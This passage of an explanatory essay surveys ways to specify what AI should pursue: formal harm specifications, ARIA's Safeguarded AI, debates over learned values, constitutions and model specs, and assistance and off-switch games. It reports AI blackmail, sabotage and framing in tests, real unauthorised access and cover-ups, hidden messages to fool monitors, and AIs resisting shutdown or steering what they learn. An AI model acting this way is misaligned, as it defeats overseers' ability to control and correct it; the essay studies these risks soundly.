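The threshold also reduces only the optimisation pressure that comes from the specification itself. The AI may be pursuing another objective, such as low fuel costs, and its search for the cheapest plan that just passes may find any gap in the rule. The paper acknowledges this problem, an instance of Goodhart's law, and concludes that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the AI is a strong planner.

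### A worked example: harm compared with doing nothing

One natural safety rule limits how much an AI may add to the risk that already exists. For the charity, in words:

*Over the next 24 hours, the delivery plan may raise the chance that someone gets food poisoning by at most one in a thousand, compared with leaving the vans parked.*

To write this in notation, let *H* be the event that someone gets food poisoning, π the proposed plan and π₀ the plan of leaving the vans parked. The world model *m* contains several probability distributions *p*, because nobody knows how reliable the refrigerators are. The rule is then:

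*p*(*H* | π) − *p*(*H* | π₀) ≤ 0.001, for every *p* in *m*

Suppose the chance of food poisoning with the vans parked is 0.20%. Sending the chicken to the pantry raises it to 0.22% if refrigerators are reliable and 0.28% if they often fail. The larger increase is 0.08 percentage points, below the limit of 0.10, so the plan passes. Sending the chicken to the shelter, which has no refrigerator, raises the chance to 2.2%, so that plan fails. Nobody had to estimate how likely the refrigerators are to be unreliable, because a plan must pass either way. But this also means that a single pessimistic distribution can block a good plan.

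In the paper's general notation, a specification ψ gives each policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. Here the number is the largest increase in risk, with decreases counted as zero:

ψ(π, *m*) = max(0, largest value of *p*(*H* | π) − *p*(*H* | π₀) over all *p* in *m*)

The verifier calculates or bounds this number, and the permitted range runs from 0 to 0.001.

The formula is exact, but it contains several choices that only people can make. Parking the vans always satisfies it, however many people go hungry, because *H* covers only food poisoning. The charity therefore needs a separate specification for the task. Ammann describes the combination as a *reach-avoid* problem, in which the system must reach a target while avoiding forbidden states. "Doing nothing" is also a poor baseline in some settings. The paper points out that switching off the controller of a moving car is dangerous,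 so a rule that allowed anything no worse than switching it off would allow dangerous driving.

An appendix to the paper suggests a more general definition of harm, based on causes. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default utility, which is what someone could normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative action would have led to a better one. Say a shelter resident's default utility is 0.6, the value of an ordinary day. Spoiled chicken lowers the resident's utility to 0.2, which is harm. If a good dinner goes to someone else, the resident stays at 0.6 and misses a benefit but isn't harmed.

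If we raise the default to 0.8 because people in a rich city can expect a hot meal, the missed dinner also counts as harm. So the definition still needs a value criterion, but it puts much of that criterion into the default and the utilities, where people can at least see it and argue about it. The paper calls the definition a starting point and admits that applying it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

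### Safeguarded AI and its change of direction

The largest attempt to build these tools is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Funded projects* page. David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, launched it and led it for almost three years. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

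The plan included funding a dedicated team to train AI systems for this kind of work. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said the agency had cancelled the competition to choose that team shortly before applications closed because frontier models had improved faster than expected, and many of the abilities the team was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive anyway. Dalrymple had thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be chosen. The programme would instead extend its toolkit for writing and checking mathematical models beyond the control of physical systems to include software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure that now communicates over the open internet, such as power grids and water systems.

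Ammann took over as director in 2026 and published a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May. Under it, the £18 million once intended for training models goes to the toolkit. The second reason it gives for the pivot is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The thesis is especially relevant to the two-stage plan because it predicts that trust will shift to the specifications as proofs become easier to produce. If AI agents can produce enormous proofs that a small program checks, people no longer need to trust the agents' reasoning. As Ammann puts it, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". But a flawless proof can show that a system follows a rule that was mistranslated. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025)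 describes the old engineering distinction between verification ("did I build the system right?") and validation ("did I build the right system?"). Easier proofs help with verification but not with validation.

The programme therefore calls for new tools for elicitation and auditing. *Elicitation* means helping people work out and express their goals and requirements, including knowledge that is hard to put into words or spread across several people. *Auditing* means giving people good reasons to trust a specification, for instance by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The thesis also calls for fair ways to combine the preferences of people who disagree about acceptable risks. It reports no results on these aims yet. It also leaves open how much AI can help, since that still depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are.

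### Whether anyone can formalise harm

Critics doubt that a formal specification can capture what people mean by safety. The paper itself explains why it would be hard to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on so many facts about the person and the world that the rule would need an extremely detailed world model. The developer could instead forbid advice that the AI *believes* is harmful, but nobody can reliably read the beliefs of a black-box model. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

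Ammann's reply to critics largely accepts this. Ammann writes that guaranteed safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain, and that it is less suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It should work better for electrical grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well. In those settings, a specification can identify forbidden states without defining harm in general. These limits are sensible, but they exclude the most widely used AI products.

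A harder case is an AI clever enough to manipulate the people who read its answers. It could hide a message in an answer that passes every check. Ammann proposes requiring one proof that the answer is correct and another that it is the only correct answer. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 delivery routes were all acceptable, the choice between them could convey ten bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Where requiring a unique answer is too strict, Ammann would accept a limit on the information the choice can convey.

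The method is clever, but it would apply to only some of the work people want from AI. A commenter on the post asked what fraction of economically valuable work could meet such a standard. The question is fair because most useful requests, such as writing a report or designing a building, have a vast number of acceptable answers.

### Whether the world model can be good enough

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects that the three-part design moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

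The main reply is that a model can be vague and still be right. For example, it can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Ammann calls such a model a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows for everything that could happen, and perhaps for much that could not. A proof that covers all those possibilities also covers what actually happens. This also answers the complaint that modellers could never measure the starting conditions precisely enough, because they only need ranges that are sure to contain the true values.

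The dispute over machines that make DNA shows how much a limited specification can achieve. In an earlier paper, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that such machines should require a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean a proof that each sequence is safe for humans, which would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Ammann answers that a rough check could be enough for viruses. It would compare each protein in the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any pair might let the virus in. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it would not necessarily catch toxins, which the specification in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is also supposed to cover.

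Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's post, says the proposal was much simpler. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. This seems far more achievable, mainly because the board does the difficult part, deciding which sequences are safe. If the experts on the board are wrong, the machine could make something dangerous even though it provably obeys the list.

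Uncertainty about the model also limits how long a guarantee lasts. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is about 99% for 10 steps, 90% for 100 and 37% for 1,000. Nobody can prove the value of ε either, so it has to be estimated from how well the model has performed.

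One response is to verify plans for short periods and renew the guarantee. In the design Ammann describes, a capable AI controls the system, and a simpler backup controller stands by. The verifier only has to show that, for the next couple of steps, the backup could still bring the system to safety. If it can't show that, the backup takes over. A monitor also compares the world model's predictions with what happens, and switches to the backup if they diverge.

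Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if anyone really believed they had a guarantee. That is a little unfair, because the guarantee always depended on the model being accurate, and the monitor checks whether it is. Still, "guaranteed" seems an unfortunate name, and even a commenter who works on the approach called it a misnomer.

Ammann also argues, correctly, that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit. The paper goes further, claiming that if nobody can model the world well enough to guarantee a property, presumably no method can ensure it. That claim is too strong, since people often have good grounds for trusting something, such as a long record of safe use, without a model that could support a proof.

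### Proving is getting easier faster than specifying

Hatfield-Dodds complains more broadly that supporters use well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but use dangerous general AI to argue that it is important. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the whole agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration.

Since then, AI has quickly become better at writing proofs. Alcides Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, reports that an AI agent from the company Harmonic fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic with large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. But the original program served as the specification, so nobody had to formalise an unstated wish. The paper's own example of translating code between programming languages has the same advantage.

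Firewalls are in between. Engineers already know how to state many security properties formally, though they must still choose which attacks to consider. A verified firewall would meet part of Hatfield-Dodds's demand for a demonstration and would protect people against real attacks. But it would provide much less evidence that AI can help a charity or a country turn an unclear idea of harm into a specification worth proving.

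## Third view: ordinary language read by a capable model is precise enough

Supporters of the third view think a criterion can stay in ordinary language if the AI reading it is capable enough. Suppose the food charity gives a language model its original sentence, "send it where need is greatest, but do not wear out the drivers", along with the day's donations and a description of each recipient. The model will probably take into account that the shelter has no refrigerator and send the chicken elsewhere. Nobody has to write a rule about refrigerators, because the model can draw on background knowledge that cooked chicken spoils and that charities don't want to make people ill.

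The sentence still doesn't specify how many minutes of driving a point of poverty is worth. The model has to pick a sensible balance or ask, as a new dispatcher would. That may be acceptable, since people run most organisations on instructions that are no more exact. But the precision now depends on the reader as well as the text, so two models could follow the same sentence and deliver to different places.

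### Barnett's argument

The researcher Matthew Barnett argued for this view in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. He was responding to Soares, Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had for years illustrated the difficulty of specifying values with stories about wishes taken literally. In one of Yudkowsky's, someone wishes their mother were further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. Soares borrowed another from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magical broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. GPT-4, by contrast, generally did what people meant, even when they hadn't spelled it out.

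Barnett concluded that specifying values had turned out easier than MIRI expected, because GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad nearly as well as an ordinary person and would do so when asked, in words anyone could read. Understanding people would not have been enough for this argument, since an AI could understand them perfectly and still lie or stay silent when asked. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask such a model about almost any outcome and use its answers as a value function.

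Barnett did not claim that an AI would care about those answers. But Barnett thought MIRI had expected two problems to be hard, capturing what people mean and making an AI act on it, and that the first now looked much easier.

One participant in the debate summed this up by saying that a program that once seemed to need an immense description of human values can now use a single line that asks GPT what is good. Barnett accepted the summary. A critic replied that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers. Others thought this comparison unfair, because a person on the phone is slower than the AI and can't take in all the context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision. The critic still had a point, because how well a short instruction works depends on the judgement of whoever or whatever answers it.

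### Whether a model that knows will care

Yudkowsky replied that it had never seemed hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of, and that the hard part was getting the same thing into its preferences. The complexity of human values makes that harder, because developers would have to instil something intricate with methods that are unreliable even for something simple. Yudkowsky compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might well be useful if anyone could build the machine but are no reason to expect that anyone can.

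Bensinger explained why preferences should be harder to get right than knowledge. An AI that reasons badly about biochemistry will probably also reason badly about economics and fail at many tasks, but an AI that cares less about people need not be any worse at either subject. Becoming more capable therefore tends to correct an AI's beliefs but not its values. An AI that has acquired half of the right values is also under no pressure to acquire the rest.

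A commenter objected that developers decide which behaviour training rewards. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, an AI loses reward for bad values just as it does for false beliefs. Bensinger answered that an AI can earn those rewards for the wrong reason. An AI that only wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes it will get further by doing what its trainers want, would score as well as one that shares their values. Rewards clearly shape what models do in situations like the ones in training. Neither argument settles whether they also produce the intended motive, which is an empirical question and difficult to test from outside.

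Better models may also help less than they seem to. Another participant pointed out that as an AI's picture of the world improves, every goal becomes easier to express in terms of it, including the wrong ones. Whether training finds the intended goal depends on how easy that goal is to find compared with others that would earn the same score.

Some people hold a view in between. One contributor thought that current models do care about users' preferences, and that the real question is whether powerful models would do so robustly. Models that resist *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions) without extra filters could change this contributor's mind. A later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, suggests that even AIs with alien motives might be reliable enough for real use. Its author is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares but shares their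 alarm at the idea of having to try this with AIs smarter than people.

### Two meanings of "human values"

Soares objected for a different reason. He argued that the hard part of specifying values is singling out something that stays good when a very powerful AI optimises for it. He thought knowing to call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre was never the hard part. Sensible answers to ethical dilemmas don't provide such a target, because an AI optimising for people's approval could produce things that only look good to them.

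Barnett asked whether ordinary people can single out such a thing. Soares replied that they can't do it directly, or in a form that a superintelligence could use, but that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, much as supporters of the first view propose. But Soares didn't want a language model's idea of a human to replace the human in such an indirect definition, because small errors in the model's picture of how people reflect could grow into a very different conclusion.

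An Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub is less worried by that prospect. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), evhub considers the choice between the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, and that of a median human "a pretty close call", and would probably pick Claude. This is only an informed hunch, because nobody can compute either one, and evhub also worries seriously in the same essay about aligning future models.

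One commenter noticed that the two sides were using "human values" in different senses. Barnett meant what people say when asked what they value or what they would do in various situations. GPT-4 can provide those answers, and so can an ordinary person. The people at MIRI meant something closer to coherent extrapolated volition. To work that out, an AI would have to come up with new moral ideas and arguments. The commenter compared this to making original scientific discoveries and judged it far beyond GPT-4.

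Barnett agreed that the full problem as Yudkowsky imagined it requires the more demanding sense. But Yudkowsky had also recommended building AI for limited tasks before attempting one that acts on its own view of the good. To cure cancer without terrible side effects, an AI needs to know what people would count as a terrible side effect, but it doesn't need a complete theory of value.

Barnett seems to be right on this narrower claim. A model that interprets the charity's sentence sensibly is an advance on the four-number reward functions that experts got wrong. But it is much weaker evidence about an AI with the power to remake the world, because people could no longer check the results with everyday judgement. Soares also counted choosing what to optimise for as less than 20% of the alignment problem, so even a complete solution to that part would leave most of the problem unsolved.

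### From a list of principles to a description of character

Meanwhile, developers have started using ordinary language. The method began with Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022. Developers had usually made models helpful and harmless by collecting thousands of human ratings. GenAI Systems Lab's *Constitutional AI* explains that this was slow and expensive, and that nobody could audit the preferences because they existed only in the raters' heads.

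Anthropic wrote down a set of principles instead. A model answered a request, criticised its own answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In a later stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle, and these choices replaced human judgements of harmlessness.

People can read a criterion written in ordinary language. TDWI's *Constitutional AI* (2026), an explainer, calls this legibility a safety property in itself, because outsiders can ask whether the values are good and whether the model follows them. Legibility doesn't settle whose values to write down, although some developers have tried asking the public.

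The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies more on judgement about the situation than the earlier one, which focused on explicit principles and guardrails, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). It keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases but mostly explains to Claude why it should act in certain ways. For example, Anthropic asks Claude to prioritise, for now, not undermining appropriate human oversight, and explains that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. In an unforeseen case, a model that knows the reason for a rule can at least work out what the rule was for.

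Anthropic wrote the document primarily for Claude and treats it as the final authority, so all other guidance and training should be consistent with it. It is more than twice as long as an earlier version known as the "soul document", according to *Claude's new constitution*. Anthropic names Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors and includes "several Claude models" among the others, though an author list can't show how much the models contributed.

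OpenAI moved in a similar direction when it reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations their instructions don't address.

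Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation of OpenAI's updated Model Spec. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the limits both have set. A new subsection covers how the model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. OpenAI also dropped most of its style rules, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). All this relies on the ability that impressed Barnett, acting on what someone meant when they haven't fully said it.

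The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. This is a serious problem for a specification in ordinary language, which relies on examples for much of the information that a formula gives in numbers. An example in which the neediest recipient is also the nearest has an obvious answer, so it doesn't help the charity set the weight *k*.

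OpenAI also acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company is looking for training methods that would help models absorb the principles.

### How a document becomes training data

The most detailed public account of how this can work is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes two ways to turn the constitution into training data. In the first, language models write many documents about the constitution, plus fictional stories about AIs that behave well, and the new model learns from them much as it learned from ordinary text. In the second, AI models write conversations in which an assistant gives advice that fits the constitution. The new model then goes through reinforcement learning.

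The advice conversations come from a pipeline in which Claude does most of the work. The refrigerator case below is invented.

1. The researchers divide the constitution into sections, such as one on honesty.
2. Claude drafts a request for help with a difficult problem related to the section. For example, a food bank manager wants to hide a broken refrigerator from an inspector, because closing for a week would leave people hungry.
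3. Claude reviews the request and improves it.
4. A model writes a reply, with extra instructions encouraging it to follow the constitution.
5. Claude rereads the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrites the reply to match the section as closely as possible.

The final rewrite matters most. When the researchers left it out, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of test cases, compared with about 1% for the full pipeline. Leaving out the review of the request made little difference.

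This resembles the two-stage plan in that an AI turns a general document into thousands of decided cases. People can read the document, but the new model learns largely from an older model's interpretation of it, so the older model must already be a fairly good reader. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they were trying to remove. In a related experiment, they used Anthropic's model for scoring answers to select training examples. This worked less well than a simple filter for good behaviour, and they think the scoring model had a poor sense of what was appropriate in those situations.

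### Whether the training carries over to new situations

Kutasov and colleagues tested models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers mainly blame its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, whereas the AI in the dilemmas acted on its own with software tools. Without training for that setting, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI in science fiction. It misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

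They then trained copies of the model on different kinds of data.

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
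| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.)

Thousands of examples of good behaviour did surprisingly little on their own, and adding the reasons made a big difference. The advice conversations, in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, are better evidence that the training carries over to new situations, because they look much less like the tests. Training on them matched the best result with about 1/28 of the data, and the resulting model also misbehaved least in a broader automated audit. Training on close copies of the tests can be misleading, because it reduces misbehaviour on the tests but does little to reduce it elsewhere.

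In another experiment, documents about the constitution combined with stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories didn't target blackmail. In smaller models, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers had worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without absorbing it, but models that remembered it better also behaved better. However, the models answered differently when asked about their own beliefs than when asked about Claude's, and this gap remained even in the later Claude Opus 4.5. Perhaps these models have learned Claude's character without fully adopting it, which would be a mild form of the problem that Yudkowsky described.

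The evidence is also limited because most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models, and the dilemmas cover only a few kinds of wrongdoing. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat for reward if its training encourages that, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't tested.

Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, gave a less encouraging assessment. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned cases where Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

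Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers some of these incidents. In three of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, after a configuration error connected them to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online. This was not normal use, because the testers had deliberately switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. But Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to two alignment failures, which it calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A constitution that explains its reasons should help prevent both of these failures of judgement. Anthropic has applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 was presumably trained with them.

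The two assessments are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that the most obvious kind of training barely carried over, and even with their best documents the blackmail rate was still 19%. Explaining the reasons behind a rule does seem to improve behaviour in situations the training never covered. Nobody can yet predict how far the improvement will extend, and the real incidents suggest it can fail when an agent is focused on a task.

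Carry-over is easier to achieve when developers can measure the failure they want to fix. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But each problem already had a public benchmark for the agents to improve on, whereas developers write constitutions partly for situations nobody has thought of yet, which have no benchmark.

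## Fourth view: no learned criterion should be treated as final

People who hold the fourth view expect any criterion an AI has learned to be wrong or incomplete somewhere, so they object to the second stage of the plan, which treats the specification as finished. Some, led by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, think that people do have a criterion and that the AI should keep learning it for as long as it acts. Others doubt that human values are a single object that anyone could capture.

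### Assistance games

Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which is best known for work on the *assistance game*, a model in which a human and an AI both aim to satisfy the human's preferences. The human knows those preferences, at least roughly, but the AI has to start with many guesses about them. It gives each guess a probability and treats whatever the human does as evidence about which one is right.

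Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a babysitting robot ordered to take the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire, and the mother is barricading the door and screaming at the robot to stop. A robot with a fixed goal keeps trying to leave. A robot in an assistance game treats the barricade as strong evidence that it has misjudged what she wants, so it stays home.

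The formalisation is therefore never finished. The AI still optimises, by maximising its estimate of how well an action satisfies the human, averaged over its guesses about what the human values. But asking, waiting or acting cautiously can now be the best action, because each can improve the estimate.

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a system called AssistanceZero as the first approach that scales. AssistanceZero gave useful help in the block-building game Minecraft, where the human could have any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. But a goal in Minecraft is much easier to write down than what a charity means by need.

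### The off-switch game, with numbers

An AI with a fixed goal normally has a reason to avoid being switched off because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to work out when an uncertain AI would behave differently. The AI has a plan, and it can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off, and being off is worth zero.

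Suppose the food charity's AI is considering moving all deliveries to the night. It thinks there is a 60% chance that this is worth 10 points to the charity, and a 40% chance that it costs 10 points because drivers would quit. The manager knows which is true. The AI's options are worth:

- acting without asking: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- proposing the plan and waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

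Waiting is best because the manager stops the plan only when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the plan could turn out either way. If *U* is the plan's value to the human, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is:

Δ = the smaller of P(*U* > 0) × E[*U* | *U* > 0] and P(*U* < 0) × E[−*U* | *U* < 0]

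The first quantity is the expected gain the AI would miss by switching itself off, and the second is the expected harm it would risk by acting. In the example they are 6 and 4, so Δ = 4, which equals 6 − 2.

Real managers make mistakes, so suppose the manager gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, and let *q* be the AI's probability that the plan is bad. With gains and losses of 10 points, waiting beats acting by 10 × (*q* − *e*) points. The AI therefore defers only while it thinks it is more likely to be wrong than the manager is.

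| AI's probability that the plan is bad | Act without asking | Wait for a manager who never errs | Wait for a manager who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 10% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 5% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

With the fallible manager, the AI is indifferent at 10% and acts on its own below that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model error more realistically, making it rarer as the stakes rise, and find the same trade-off. Sometimes ignoring the human is clearly right. Their example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

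A person's ignorance can have the same effect as irrationality. *The Oversight Game* mentions a 2025 result that private information can lead even an aligned AI to resist shutdown. If the charity's AI has read a refrigerator sensor that the manager can't see, it may expect the manager to stop a good plan.

Designers can't fix this by making the AI as unsure as possible. An AI that is less certain than its evidence warrants has trouble picking out plans worth proposing, and the loss grows with the number of plans to choose from. The AI's uncertainty has to be accurate, which is hard to achieve when it concerns what people value.

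### An AI that has learned all it can

The AI in this game defers because the human knows something it can't find out any other way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that an AI with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

The main objection to assistance games from MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, was that an AI has no further reason to defer to humans once it has learned all it can about their preferences. MIRI called this problem *fully updated deference*. A clever AI can also foresee reaching that point, so it has a reason to resist being switched off now.

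Astral Codex Ten illustrates the objection with an AI that has narrowed down what people want to either red paperclips or yellow staples. Suppose that guessing would achieve half of what the AI could achieve if it knew the answer, and people left to themselves would achieve 60%. The AI would do better by letting people switch it off than by guessing. But it could also refuse, study people until it knows the answer, and then achieve nearly 100%.

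This would be fine if the AI's final beliefs were true. That depends on the rule it uses to infer preferences from behaviour, which someone has to write. People act against their own interests, change their minds and have terrible days, so the rule must also specify which behaviour counts. If the rule gives the true answer zero probability, further evidence can't help, and the AI will interpret even people's protests as evidence about which of the wrong answers is right.

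*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a game with a single programming error to show how this goes wrong. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human values. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the AI read −50 as +54. The faulty AI then prefers the risky action whatever it learns about the human, because it expects at least 2 points from it. In 5% of cases, the AI has the error and the risky action is actually worth −50. These cases lower the average score by 2.5 points, which is more than all the other cases can add.

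Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no incentive to obey it. If the programmers instead hard-code the AI to shut down on command, the human can earn 0.9 points on average. But even this fails if the AI finds a way to avoid situations in which the human can give the command. Carey concludes that safety should depend on one small, verified shutdown module, because an entire model of human values can't realistically be expected to be free of errors.

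### Russell's replies

Astral Codex Ten also published a short exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell thought the paperclip example misrepresented the proposal. He argued that an AI can become certain of something so wrong only if its designers ruled out everything else from the start, which they shouldn't do. He added that if the exact truth is missing but the AI settles on a near miss that delivers 99.9% of the value, people are still probably much better off than they would be on their own. Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule people currently know how to state would end up far from human values, and that maximising the result would destroy everything people care about.

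Russell also asked what is wrong with an AI that resists shutdown only to keep observing. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, nobody needs to stop the AI. If it might cause harm, perhaps because the AI is blocking a railway line, the AI can't be sure that people would allow it, so it has a reason to ask. Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops asking when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, however much doubt remains.

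Russell and Yudkowsky were closer on whether learning values improves on writing them down. Russell compared a rule for learning values to an algorithm for square roots, which is far more useful than a guess at the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky accepted that a correct rule would almost certainly be much simpler than a full description of human preferences. But he thought that although an AI with a perfect rule would never need correcting, an AI with a flawed one wouldn't let anybody fix it.

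According to Astral Codex Ten, the main question is whether the AI could end up with a model of human preferences that is wrong beyond correction. That seems right, and the off-switch game does not rule out this outcome. With his 99.9% figure, Russell assumes that a small error in the criterion causes a small loss, which experiments on overoptimisation give some reason to doubt. Uncertainty could still be useful for a while, since an AI with much left to learn has a reason to listen to people, and researchers could use that time to improve the learning rule. How much time they have depends on how quickly the AI learns about people.

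Other researchers want deference that doesn't depend on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of separate utility functions can guarantee such deference in a generalised off-switch game. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Christiano's suggestion to reward deference directly during training and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown. Anthropic expresses a version of the same idea in ordinary language by asking Claude to put human oversight first for now.

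### An AI that steers what it learns

An AI that is still learning its values already has some, and they may give it a reason to influence the lesson. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows this with an AI that is split equally between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmers which is right, and it already knows that they would say cake. Its options are worth:

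- asking, then making one cake, which it would by then value fully: 1 × 1 = 1
- not asking, then causing three deaths, which it still half values: 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

So the AI doesn't ask, though it would have gone to great lengths to get the answer if cakes had been easier to produce. A subtler AI could get the answer it prefers by, for instance, questioning people when they are tired. Armstrong also points out that people react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person than to pushing someone in front of it. An AI could present whichever version suits it and generalise from the response.

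The AI knows what it would hear but doesn't take it into account. Armstrong proposes a condition called *conservation of expected ethics* to prevent this. For every set of values *u* and every action *a*:

P(*u* is correct) = the AI's expected future value of P(*u* is correct) if it does *a*

The AI can still learn, but it can't predict which way learning will change its values. If it knows that it would hear "cake", it must already value cake, and three deaths are worth nothing to it whether or not it asks. The condition must also hold given any particular fact. Otherwise an AI that expected to hear "the right option is whichever is harder" would still avoid asking, because the answer would limit it to one cake or one death when it could have produced three of something.

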